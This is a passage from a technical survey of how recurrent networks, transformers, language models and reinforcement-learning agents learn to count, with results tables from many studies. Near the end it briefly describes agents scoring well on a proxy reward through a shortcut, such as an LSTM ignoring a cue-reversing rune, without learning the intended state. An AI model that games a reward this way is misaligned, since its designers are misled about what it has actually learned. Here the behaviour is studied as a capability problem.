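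Their task is also easier on a recurrent network in some ways. Because of the starting numbers, the training data include every output up to 100. A network that starts at 50 and reads 50 symbols passes through every value from 51 to 100, so if it stores the current number in its memory, the test contains only values it has already encountered, and only the length of the row is new. The count also never has to come back down to zero, so unequal steps up and down can't cause an error. The task is harder in that the network has to output the exact number at every step, not just whether it is zero.

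Reported accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Chang and Bisk report the best of five training runs, at whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test, because they wanted to know what each design could achieve. El-Naggar and colleagues average the results of ten networks that they chose without looking at performance on the long strings. Chang and Bisk also average accuracy over positions, which can give a much higher score than the share of strings that are entirely correct, unless both are 100%. A network that makes its first error at position 917 of every string gets more than 91% of positions right but no string entirely right. An agent that has to stop after exactly N visits fails the episode if its final count is wrong, so scoring whole strings is closer to what a designer needs.

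LSTMs can learn to count from a single training example. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks to turn one row of a's into an equally long row of b's. The example fits the rules "copy the length" and "always write this many b's" equally well. When the row had 40 a's, all 100 LSTMs without an attention mechanism learned to copy the length, as did 97 of 100 when it had 30. None did when it had 10. Convolutional networks and transformers nearly always learned to write a fixed number of b's instead.

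However, the test rows were all within ten symbols of the training example's length, so the experiment provides little evidence of how precisely LSTMs count over long ranges. But it suggests that LSTMs have a strong tendency to count when the training data also fit other rules. The LSTMs in El-Naggar's experiments seem to have trouble because the counter they learn is slightly inaccurate.

### Newer recurrent models

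Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs are slow to train on long sequences because each step depends on the result of the previous one. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba, and related designs such as RWKV, avoid this by updating their memory linearly, so training can process a whole sequence in parallel. Chang and Bisk found that these models generally counted less reliably than the older ones.

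| Model | Main task, 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Counting modulo 10, 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| S4 | 96 / 100 / 100% | 98 / 100 / 100% |
| Mamba | 8 / 100 / 98% | 12 / 11 / 17% |
| RWKV-v6 | 29 / 31 / 94% | 8 / 11 / 13% |

(Accuracy on rows longer than those in training, for the best of five runs.)

S4 did well on these two tasks but scored at most 73% when it had to keep ten separate counts, which Mamba and RWKV did almost perfectly. No newer model passed all six versions of the task.

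Chang and Bisk suspect that the linear update causes the failures because it limits how the memory can change. That can't fully explain failures at plain counting, since the linear cell with U = 1 counts perfectly. RWKV may also fail because its update multiplies the previous memory by a decay factor at each step. This builds the leak from the drift example into the design, though training can make the factor depend on the input. Counting modulo 10, however, requires the memory to return to its starting point every ten symbols, which a single linear cell that only adds can't do.

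### Putting an exact counter inside the network

If training can't find an exact counter, the designer can supply one and let the network learn when to use it. El-Naggar's thesis does this with a module that stores a whole number and receives two signals, "push" and "pop", from the rest of the network. The module adds one if push exceeds its threshold and is the larger signal, and subtracts one if the same is true of pop. If neither signal exceeds its threshold, the number stays the same. The number can't go below zero, so the module uses a second number to count pops made at zero and thereby detect unmatched closing brackets.

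The count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and ordinary training can't pass through it. El-Naggar therefore defines artificial gradients. The gradient of the count is +1 for the push signal and −1 for the pop signal. If the count is already zero, the pop signal gets 0 and the gradient goes to the record of failed pops instead. These values determine which way training adjusts each signal, while the count stays a whole number. Networks with the module performed better on Dyck-1 than standard recurrent networks.

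Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata*, made the counter differentiable instead. Their counter is a stack with only one kind of item, so its height is the count, and the network stores a probability for each possible height. At each symbol, the network assigns probabilities to four actions (push, pop, stay and reset) and uses them to update the height probabilities. An extra loss term favours action probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that the trained network behaves like an ordinary automaton. The action probabilities depend on whether the stack is empty but not on how high it is, so a rule that works at a height of 5 also works at 500.

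The researchers trained the counter network on strings of brackets nested up to 13 deep and compared it with an LSTM that had the same number of trainable weights. The LSTM learned faster, but its accuracy fell on much deeper strings, while the counter network's stayed high. The researchers could also read the learned automaton directly from the counter network, which would make a policy built this way easier to audit.

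Both designs remove all or nearly all of the drift, but the network still has to recognize the right events. If it mistakes another cell for A, even an exact counter will store the wrong number. In these experiments, the network received every bracket as a clean symbol and had the correct answers to learn from. A policy with a built-in counter would have to learn from reward which events to count.

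### Changing the training

Other researchers have kept the general design of a recurrent model and changed how they train it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that models fail on long sequences because those sequences produce memory states that never occurred in training. Training normally starts every sequence with an empty memory, so the model learns to handle only the states it can reach from there in a limited number of steps.

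They tried four ways of starting with something else in memory. Starting from random noise helped little. Noise with the same mean and variance as real memory states worked better, though not for the largest model. The best methods started from the final state of an unrelated sequence, which they call state passing, or of the previous chunk of the same long text. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens continued to predict text well up to 128,000 tokens.

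It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to counting, which they didn't test. Text prediction depends mostly on recent words, and state passing made the models less sensitive to distant ones, but a count depends on the first visit to A as much as on the last. The methods also helped on tasks that require distant information. With the matched noise, one model found a five-digit number hidden in a text of 256,000 tokens. But on exact copying, which is perhaps closer to counting, state passing only raised accuracy from 27% to 47% at three times the longest training length.

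To teach a network to count, state passing would also have to be changed so that the correct answers continue from the count in the memory passed on from another episode. If that count is 30 but the correct answers for the new episode start from zero, the network learns to ignore the old count. Chang and Bisk's use of starting numbers is similar, and may be part of why their recurrent networks did so well.

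Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, changed the model and the length of the training data. Their model applies the same learned operation to neighbouring pairs of symbols, then to pairs of the results, and so on until one summary is left, rather than reading the sequence from left to right. A string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds, so no symbol's information has to pass through hundreds of updates. They designed the operation to be roughly associative, meaning that how the symbols are grouped should make little difference, as with addition.

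Among other tasks, they used Dyck-1 with a limit on how many brackets can be open at once. A finite automaton can handle this, so it tests counting only up to a fixed cap. The models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and took tests on lengths from 41 to 500:

| Most brackets open at once | Simple RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent model) | Log-depth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
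| 8 | 99.2% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 12 | 92.7% | 82.1% | 74.6% | 96.0% |

(Average accuracy over three training runs.)

The LSTM got worse as the cap rose, even though 12 is a small number. Longer training strings helped more than the choice of model. When the log-depth model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, it scored at least 99.9% with caps of 8 and 12. The simple network also tended to improve, but its results still varied a lot between runs with a cap of 12. Pert and colleagues traced the remaining errors to combinations of partial strings that rarely occur in short training data. The log-depth model would have to be adapted before it could serve as a policy, because it gives one answer after a finished sequence, while an agent has to act at every step.

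LetterEnv also has too few difficult examples, because its coin flip seldom produces a high count. To train a recurrent policy to count to 30, a designer could change the coin-flip rule during training so that large values of N are as common as small ones, and vary how far the agent has to walk between A and C.

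## Training a transformer to count

A transformer policy has no running total to update, so any count has to come out of the way attention combines the stored steps.

### A count comes out as a proportion

A transformer computes attention in units called heads. The weights in each head add up to one, so its output is a weighted average of the values from the stored steps. Suppose a head weights all steps equally, and each step has a value of 1 if the agent visited A and 0 if it didn't. After k visits in n steps, the head outputs k/n. The output is therefore 0.3 for both 3 visits in 10 steps and 30 visits in 100 steps.

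To tell these cases apart, the network needs to know the length of the history. Chang and Bisk describe one way to get it, using another head that also weights all steps equally. Only the first step carries a 1, so this head outputs 1/n, where n is the number of steps. The output is 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.01 after 100, and dividing 0.3 by it gives the right counts, 3 and 30. But attention doesn't divide, so the layers that follow have to learn division from examples. In an episode longer than any in training, 1/n is also smaller than it ever was in training.

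Precision is also a problem, because one more visit changes the proportion by about 0.01 after 100 steps and by about 0.001 after 1,000. The proportion changes even when the agent makes no new visits. If the agent visits A three times in 10 steps and then spends another 10 elsewhere, the proportion falls from 0.3 to 0.15, although the count is still three.

Comparing two counts is easier than finding either one. If each visit to A counts as +1 and each visit to C as −1, the average is the number of visits to C still to be made, divided by n. It is zero exactly when the two counts match, however long the episode has lasted. An agent in LetterEnv that has to stop after the right number of visits therefore does not need the division. It still has to distinguish zero from one remaining visit, a difference of only 0.001 after 1,000 steps.

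### Where positional encodings come in

Attention by itself ignores order. If every symbol in the input is identical, the average is also the same whether there are 10 symbols or 20. Transformers therefore usually receive a positional encoding, which is extra information about where each step stands in the sequence. Common kinds include:

- **Learned absolute encodings**, which add a separate learned vector for each position.
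- **Sinusoidal encodings**, which add a fixed pattern of waves.
- **Rotary encodings**, which adjust the attention weights according to the distance between two steps.

A network can also do without an encoding and rely on the fact that each step can attend only to earlier ones.

With learned absolute encodings, a network trained on 50 steps has never used the vector for position 51. A common remedy is to start numbering each training sequence at a random position, so that training covers all the vectors. The network may still fail on counts that did not occur in training.

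### Which counting tasks should generalize

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, predict which tasks a transformer can learn on short sequences and then perform on longer ones. They express each task in C-RASP, a small programming language that can count the earlier steps that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare those counts. For LetterEnv, the test for a correct stop needs little more than this:

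a(i) = number of visits to A up to step i
c(i) = number of visits to C up to step i
accept if a(i) ≤ c(i) and c(i) ≤ a(i)

Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that gives the right answers on all inputs up to length n/2 and is close to the simplest one that does, by a measure that includes the number of layers and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs up to length n. The program may use positions, but only in repeating patterns or to refer to nearby steps. If the program doesn't use positions, the result holds even without positional encodings.

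| Task | Can a finite automaton do it? | Does the theory predict generalization? |
|---|---|---|
| More 1s than 0s | No | Yes, even without positional encodings |
| Dyck-1 (balanced brackets) | No | Yes, even without positional encodings |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | No | Yes, even without positional encodings |
| Even number of a's, with no other symbols | Yes | Yes, but only with positional encodings |
| Even number of a's among other symbols (parity) | Yes | No |
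| Last symbol other than e was a b | Yes | No |

This is almost the reverse of the pattern for reward machines, which need only two states to track parity but can't recognize Dyck-1 with any finite number of states. A designer therefore can't assume that a task with a small automaton will be easy for a transformer policy.

Transformers can represent the tasks marked "no" in the table, but the model or its weights must get larger as the inputs get longer (*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, 2025). Training that favours simple solutions is therefore likely to produce one that fails on longer inputs.

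Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 150, counting a sequence as correct only if the transformer was right at every step. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer sequences only on the 13 languages that have programs.

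C-RASP has since become the "standard formalism" for such questions, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). But the original theorem doesn't specify how long the training sequences must be, and it covers only networks with absolute position encodings or none, while many language models use rotary ones. It also allows the network's internal values unlimited precision, so it doesn't address the difficulty of telling 0 from 0.001.

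### Chang and Bisk's transformers

Chang and Bisk also gave transformers the counting tasks on which their LSTMs scored 100%. The transformers had one, two or four layers and followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. As before, training rows had up to 50 symbols and test rows mostly had 51 to 100.

In the simplest version, the network counted a row of a's starting from one. Every transformer scored 0% on counts above 50, which isn't surprising because the training data never included the outputs 51 to 100. Adding the ordered list of numbers from 1 to 100 to the training data didn't help. The networks learned to reproduce the list perfectly but still scored 0% on counts above 50.

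In the main task, where each row begins with a starting number, only one of the four-layer transformers came close to a perfect score:

| Positional encoding | Count on from a starting number | Count modulo 10 | Keep ten separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned absolute | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| Scalar (position as a single number) | 84% | 12% | 98% |

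(Accuracy of four-layer transformers on rows longer than those in training, for the best of five runs.)

No encoding did well on all three tasks. Rotary encodings fail at counting modulo 10 because they change only the attention weights, and an average of identical symbols is the same whatever the weights. Chang and Bisk suspect that rotary encodings do badly with ten separate counts because they favour recent steps, whereas the network needs to weight every matching symbol equally. The kind of network that reached 99% failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows.

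The perfect scores for counting modulo 10 are consistent with the theory's prediction about parity. In a row of identical symbols, the count equals the position, so a repeating positional pattern solves the task. An agent's visits to A are scattered among other steps, so counting them is more like parity.

In the task with ten separate counts, the test rows were longer than the training rows, but no count went above ten in either. Four of the five encodings handled the longer rows well. Long episodes with small counts therefore seem less of a problem than counts not seen in training, and Chang and Bisk recommend covering every count in training. They also found that training on one symbol can help a network count another. When the training data included up to 100 b's but only 50 a's, networks with rotary encodings or no encodings could count a's up to 100 perfectly.

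### How much training data it takes

If training has to cover every count, the amount of data matters. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured the fewest examples a network needed to learn to add a row of numbers modulo m. They used the same range of lengths in training and testing, so no network had to generalize to longer rows. They considered a training set large enough if at least one of 15 runs succeeded.

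With m = 2, the task is to say whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s:

| Network and training signal | Rows of up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| Transformer, writes the running total after reading the row | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM, outputs the running total at each symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 |

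(Number of training examples needed.)

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether a network learns one method for all lengths or a separate method for each. They added up the examples needed to train a separate network for each length from 2 to 10, then divided by the number needed to train one network on all those lengths. A result above 1 means training on one length helps with the others. For addition modulo 5, the result was well above 1 for LSTMs trained either on the final answer or on a running total at each symbol. For transformers that wrote out the running total, it was 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate transformers combined.

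This is a problem for a transformer policy, since an agent's episodes vary in length and a reward at the end resembles training on the final answer only. However, addition modulo m is close to parity, which is hard for transformers in theory. Learning to check whether A and C have been visited equally often may take much less data.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, however many events it has to process. A recurrent transformer instead applies the same layers repeatedly. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on a task in which five people hold coloured balls and swap them in pairs. The network had to predict who held which ball at the end. Training used 2 to 10 swaps and supervised only the final answer.

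| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one shared layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary, seven layers | 28.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, four shared layers, twice as wide | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers, twice as wide | 38.1% | 0% |

(Share of test cases with all five balls correct.)

On 40 to 80 swaps, even the best recurrent transformers were close to chance. Performance also depended heavily on how the input represented the swaps. These networks had no positional encoding, and each swap was a single symbol. Adding sinusoidal encodings cut the smallest recurrent network's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%.

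The recurrent network ran its layers once for each swap, so the experimenters' code had to count the swaps first. That is harmless when the question is who holds the blue ball, but in a counting task it would almost give the network the answer.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, removed the need for an outside count. They trained a language model so that its output after k passes through the shared layers matched the true state after k moves, and they rescaled its internal values after each pass to stop them from drifting. After training on at most 32 moves of a similar swapping task, the model got 95.5% of 512-move sequences completely right. When it also had to decide how many passes to make, it scored 92.9%. This training needs the correct state after every move, which a designer would have to obtain by tracking the state separately. They also developed a version that learns from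 final answers alone. It scored 85% at 16 times the training length on an easier test with one question per sequence.

### Writing the count down

A model that can produce text can instead keep a written count. It can write "4 visits" after the fourth visit to A, then read that number at the next visit and write "5 visits". It then has to find the latest number and add one, rather than recover a total from an average over the whole history. In experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, writing out intermediate results in this way made the parity task learnable on rows of up to 20.

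Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied how written reasoning helps language models count. They scattered up to 20 short records through long essays and asked 12 sets of open-weight models to count them. On passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the models' median accuracy when answering immediately was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

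The attention patterns help explain the difference. When a model answered immediately, some of its attention heads spread their weight over all the records. When it reasoned in writing, it listed the records one by one, and heads focused on the next record each time.

Listing can still go wrong. If a model misses each record with probability γ, it gets all N right with probability (1 − γ)^N. With γ = 1%, that probability is 82% for 20 records and 37% for 100. Shan and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse in longer passages, where each record is harder to find. With five records, Ministral 3 8B's accuracy fell from 97% in passages of 1,000 tokens to 70% in passages of 20,000.

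Writing out the steps also doesn't guarantee that a model will generalize. Wang and colleagues trained the same small language model to write the full state after every move. It was perfect on sequences of up to 32 moves but got only 0.8% right at 256 and 512 moves.

### Storing the count in a tool

The model can also store the number in an external tool. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) gave language models an external memory that the models could read and write one step at a time. Mamba, the state-space model that did poorly at counting modulo 10, learned from worked examples of adding numbers with up to five digits. With the memory tool, it could then add numbers with 1,000 digits.

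The model had to be able to use the tool repeatedly. Malach and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed amount of memory can't solve tasks whose range of possible answers keeps growing if it can only write out its reasoning or call a tool once. The proof doesn't apply to a transformer, whose memory grows with its history, but repeated tool use has a similar practical advantage there. A counting tool needs only two commands, one to add 1 to the total and another to read it, and the model has to do the same thing at the hundredth visit as at the first.

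However, the models learned from demonstrations of correct tool use. An agent that learns only from reward would have to discover when to call the tool, and the LetterEnv agent would need extra actions to call it.

Both methods record the count outside the network's weights and internal activity, where a person or program can read it. The designer can then compare the recorded number with the true one after every event, but only if the model writes the number down. Shan and colleagues found evidence that models keep an internal count even when they list records without numbering them. The text then shows which records the model found but not its running total.

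### How far frontier language models can count

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gave 205 language models strings such as "a, a, a" and asked for the exact number of a's. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model is right more often than not. The median capacity was 50. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on, while the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

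| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41 | 51 |

(Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps mean little.)

The tests didn't include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how well the strongest current models count. It's also hard to guess from the results, because newer models sometimes had much lower capacities than older ones in the same family.

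Most models counted almost perfectly up to their limit and then failed within a narrow range, so a model that succeeds at 100 visits may still fail at 120. Some of the errors were also oddly regular. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Shan and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, but the records in their tests all differed from one another. In a row of identical a's, a model that writes "40 so far" cannot mark which a was the fortieth. When Dai and Fan had models track swapped objects instead, reasoning multiplied the number of swaps the models could handle by a median of 4.6.

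An agent's history is usually more like the records than the row of a's. In a log with entries such as "step 212: reached A", each visit has a label the model can refer to, and the model can update a written total as soon as the visit happens. Dai and Fan's limits may therefore have little bearing on an agent that keeps written notes, but they are a reason not to ask a model to count a long run of identical log entries at the end.

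The tests also didn't let models run code, which could count the a's in one line. But the code needs the right input, and when Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call, both made mistakes beyond a few hundred items. A counting tool should therefore take its events directly from the environment, so the model doesn't have to retype them.

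## Whether reward alone teaches an agent the count

The networks that learned to count brackets were shown the correct answer during training, often after every symbol. An agent in set-up (b), where the counter is hidden, gets much less feedback. In LetterEnv with a stop action, it receives only one point or none at the end of the episode, and from this it has to discover that a count matters and learn to keep it.

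### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin built a test of whether reward alone can teach an agent the count. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability one-half; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps are left, but never the automaton's state.

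In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the automaton accepts strings with an even number of 1s. If the agent controls the last step, it can always win by writing a 1 when the number of 1s so far is odd and a 0 when it is even. To do so, it must have kept track of that number.

The experimenter knows the automaton, so the best possible success rate can be worked out exactly, starting from the end. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left if the agent plays perfectly, and let p be the probability that the agent controls a step. Then

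V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise,
V(q, r) = p · max V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · mean V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, and the maximum and mean are over all symbols.

On parity, V is 1 for "even" and 0 for "odd" when no steps are left. With one step left, the agent controls the step half the time and wins. The environment controls it the other half, and the agent then wins with probability one half. The value is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75, whichever state the automaton is in. With two steps left, every symbol leads to a state worth 0.75, so the value is still 0.75, and the same holds for any greater length. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum.

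Allchin reports each agent's success rate as a fraction of this optimum. A second measurement uses a state probe, a linear classifier that predicts the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A gap near zero means the probe can't recover the state from the network's activity.

### Networks that could hold the state but didn't learn it

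With full supervision, a GRU predicted the parity state with an accuracy of 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those in training. A transformer scored 0.54 on long strings, about chance. GRUs did badly on long strings of brackets, but there the count could keep growing, while parity has only two states.

Allchin then trained the same kind of GRU from reward alone, using two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C, the simpler one, makes actions more likely if the episode turned out better than expected. PPO does the same but reuses each batch of episodes several times and limits how far the policy can change. With each algorithm, some runs gave every step full credit for the final reward, and others gave earlier steps less.

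| Algorithm and credit | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Remainder mod 3: score | Remainder mod 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

(Averages over five runs. A score of 1 is optimal. Random play scores 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on the remainder task.)

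On parity, A2C did no better than random play, and its network contained almost no information about the state. Five times as much training made no difference. On the remainder task, the same extra training raised A2C's score from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. So if an agent does no better than random play, a designer can't tell from that alone whether it needs more training or a different algorithm.

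The remainder task isn't quite a count of events. The automaton reads the string as a binary number and tracks its remainder when divided by k, so each new digit doubles the old remainder before adding to it. (With k = 2, only the last digit matters, which makes it a different and easier task than parity.) Allchin trained PPO agents with larger values of k and compared them with agents that also received training to predict the true state:

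| k | PPO score | Probe gap as a share of the reference agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The decline isn't smooth, and results varied a lot between runs for k = 5 and above. But supervised GRUs learned all these tasks perfectly, so network size doesn't explain the decline. Eleven states is also a small number compared with the 21 that a machine needs to handle LetterEnv up to N = 10.

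### Why early actions get little credit

Allchin's proposed explanation is that later random symbols can remove an early action's effect on the expected reward. Suppose the agent writes a 1 early in a parity string, and the environment later adds one random symbol. The total is then equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the agent wrote. If the agent's later choices don't respond to the symbols it sees, its early action affects the expected reward only when the agent controls every remaining step. With s steps left, the probability of this is 0.5^s, or about one in a thousand for ten steps.

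The general version is a bound on how much an early action can contribute to the learning signal. It shrinks in proportion to

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s,

where c is the probability that the agent controls a step and σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0. For remainders modulo 5 it is about 0.81, so with c = 0.5 the bound falls by roughly 10% per step. The automaton still "contains" the early action, in the sense that a different action would have led to a different final state, but the random symbols have made all final states about equally likely.

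Allchin calls this a candidate mechanism, but on parity it can't be the full explanation. The calculation above gives both states a value of 0.75 until the last step, so even a perfect agent gains nothing by choosing a 0 over a 1 before then. The agent needs to learn to remember its early actions, not to receive credit for them. The only useful feedback for that comes from the last step, in the half of episodes where the agent controls it. Until the network holds some information about the total, writing a 0 or a 1 on that step wins equally often, so training is hard to start.

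Three changes to the task or the reward helped:

- **A hold action.** Allchin added a symbol that leaves the state unchanged to the task with k = 5. An agent that has reached the accepting state can then stay there on the steps it controls, and it has more chance to correct the state near the end. The average score rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27.
- **Occasional glimpses of the state.** An extra signal showed the true state on about one step in ten and noise on the others. The score on the same task reached 0.90 and the probe gap 0.38. Training the network to predict the signal as well raised them to 0.93 and 0.47.
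- **Reward along the way.** A shaping reward based on changes in the value of the true state raised the probe gap to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 with k = 3, about as high as direct training on the state. A designer who has the automaton can do this without showing it to the agent.

A hold action isn't enough by itself, because parity already has one in writing a 0, which leaves the total unchanged. A hold action seems to help when random symbols take several steps to scramble the state, because some information about the earlier state then remains to be held.

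LetterEnv should suffer less from this problem. The agent controls every move, most moves leave the count unchanged, and nothing random affects the count once A has turned into B. In Allchin's closest task, the agent can hold a running balance steady and must finish with it at zero. PPO solved this task, though the balance had only five possible values.

Delay is still a problem, however. Ni and colleagues define the credit assignment length as the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. Take an agent in LetterEnv that has just made the first of 20 required visits to C. It has to make 19 more, at two steps each, and then stop, so it takes 39 actions for leaving C to earn more than stopping would have. An untrained agent that picks among four moves and "stop" at random has about a one in 5,000 chance of avoiding "stop" for the first 38 actions, let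 alone making the right visits. It would learn from short counts first and might hardly ever succeed at a long one.

Recurrent memory is also difficult to train because training has to pass information back through every update. *Memo* (2025) tested this in a T-maze, a corridor where a cue at the start indicates whether the agent should turn left or right at the end. An agent that repeatedly rewrote a fixed-size summary took ten times as much training to first reach full reward as one that could look back at its whole history. The agent with the summary also never held full reward for three checkpoints in a row.

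### Automata that never merge their histories

In the automata for parity and the harder remainder tasks, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. If two histories lead to different states, adding the same symbols to both therefore never brings them to the same state. Allchin calls these permutation automata. In an automaton that accepts strings ending in 101, by contrast, adding the same symbols soon brings different histories to the same state, so remembering the last few symbols is enough.

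To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton counted as failing the probe if the probe's accuracy was, on average, less than halfway from the accuracy of always guessing the most common state to perfect accuracy.

| | Failed the probe | State found, but score below 0.85 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
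| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 other automata | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The result held when Allchin used a more flexible probe or moved the threshold. But the sample deliberately included many hard permutation automata, which are rare among randomly generated ones, so 86 out of 103 isn't an estimate of how often real tasks fail. Lacking the property also doesn't guarantee success, since 40% of the other automata failed.

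A count that can go up and down is close to a permutation automaton, because adding or subtracting one never makes two different counts equal, except at a limit such as zero. So the warning applies to the counter in LetterEnv, although the agent's control over its own moves should make that counter easier to learn than Allchin's random automata.

Most of the agents that failed the probe also earned little reward. Only two of the 106 failing automata had an average score of 0.85 or more. That's somewhat reassuring for a designer worried that an agent could look competent without tracking the state. But Allchin's reward came from the true automaton, and the filter on the random automata excluded tasks where random play was already close to optimal. A Markov proxy reward gives an agent many more ways to score well without counting.

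An agent can also score well without learning what the task is meant to test. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) used a T-maze in which the agent may cross an "Invert" rune that reverses the meaning of the cue. The rune appears in 80% of episodes, so an agent that ignores it and always turns opposite to the cue is right about 80% of the time. An LSTM agent trained with PPO scored close to that, with 84%, and 78% when the corridor could also contain a rune with no effect.

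Other agents did learn the flips from reward. A transformer, a state-space model and the researchers' own agent, which combines an LSTM with a separate memory of ten slots, all scored at least 99%, even with up to three Invert runes and another rune that restored the original cue. Allchin's results might have suggested that this parity task would be hard, but it has only a few flips and the agent always makes the last move.

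### Barcodes and business processes

Allchin also looked for these structures outside invented tasks, using an algorithm that infers a finite automaton from labelled examples. One automaton, a permutation automaton with 20 states, came from the check-digit rule for EAN product barcodes. A supervised GRU learned it perfectly with enough examples, but the reward-trained agent's probe gap was only 0.03 and its score was 0.82 below the optimum.

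The other examples came from seven logs of real processes, covering procurement, clinical care, loan applications, building permits, billing and traffic fines. None produced a permutation automaton, and PPO could learn all seven. In five, the process only had to reach a certain state and stay there. In the other two, the outcome depended on the last few steps.

This suggests that many everyday workflows don't need the kind of memory that agents struggle with. However, seven logs are a small sample, and the inferred automata are finite, so they could only have approximated an unlimited count, such as one that matches every delivery to an invoice.

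### Small language models

A pretrained language model may already track some of the state, which would give it an advantage over a GRU trained from scratch. To test whether this helps, Allchin turned the automaton tasks into text and gave them to Qwen2.5 models, which are small models from 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to choose each symbol without writing out any reasoning.

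Even when trained directly on the true state, the models did worse on longer strings. On remainder tasks with k = 3, 5 and 7, they recovered 48–62% of the achievable improvement over chance on strings of eight symbols, but only 13–25% on strings of 24. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones on the longer strings.

Allchin then trained the 3-billion-parameter model from reward on strings of eight symbols, with k = 7 and control of 80% of the steps. In five of six runs, the score reached between 0.95 and 1.05 of the optimum. (Sampling error explains the scores above 1.) But an agent that remembers only the last four symbols can reach 0.96, so such a score doesn't prove that the model was tracking the full state. Four of the five runs later collapsed to 0.13, below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier plateau.

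Allchin examined two collapsed models and found that probes could still recover the state from both, although the models no longer used it to choose good actions. Some GRU agents showed the same pattern. On the task of ending a string with 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but the score was only 0.41.

### Counting when every answer earns a reward

Agents do much better when they don't have to wait until the end of the episode for a reward. In CountRecall, a task from the benchmark *POPGym* (2023), the agent watches a stream of cards and reports how many cards of a given category it has seen. It receives a reward after each answer, so credit assignment is immediate, and its answers don't affect the count. The signal is still a reward rather than the correct number, but it is much closer to supervised training than Allchin's.

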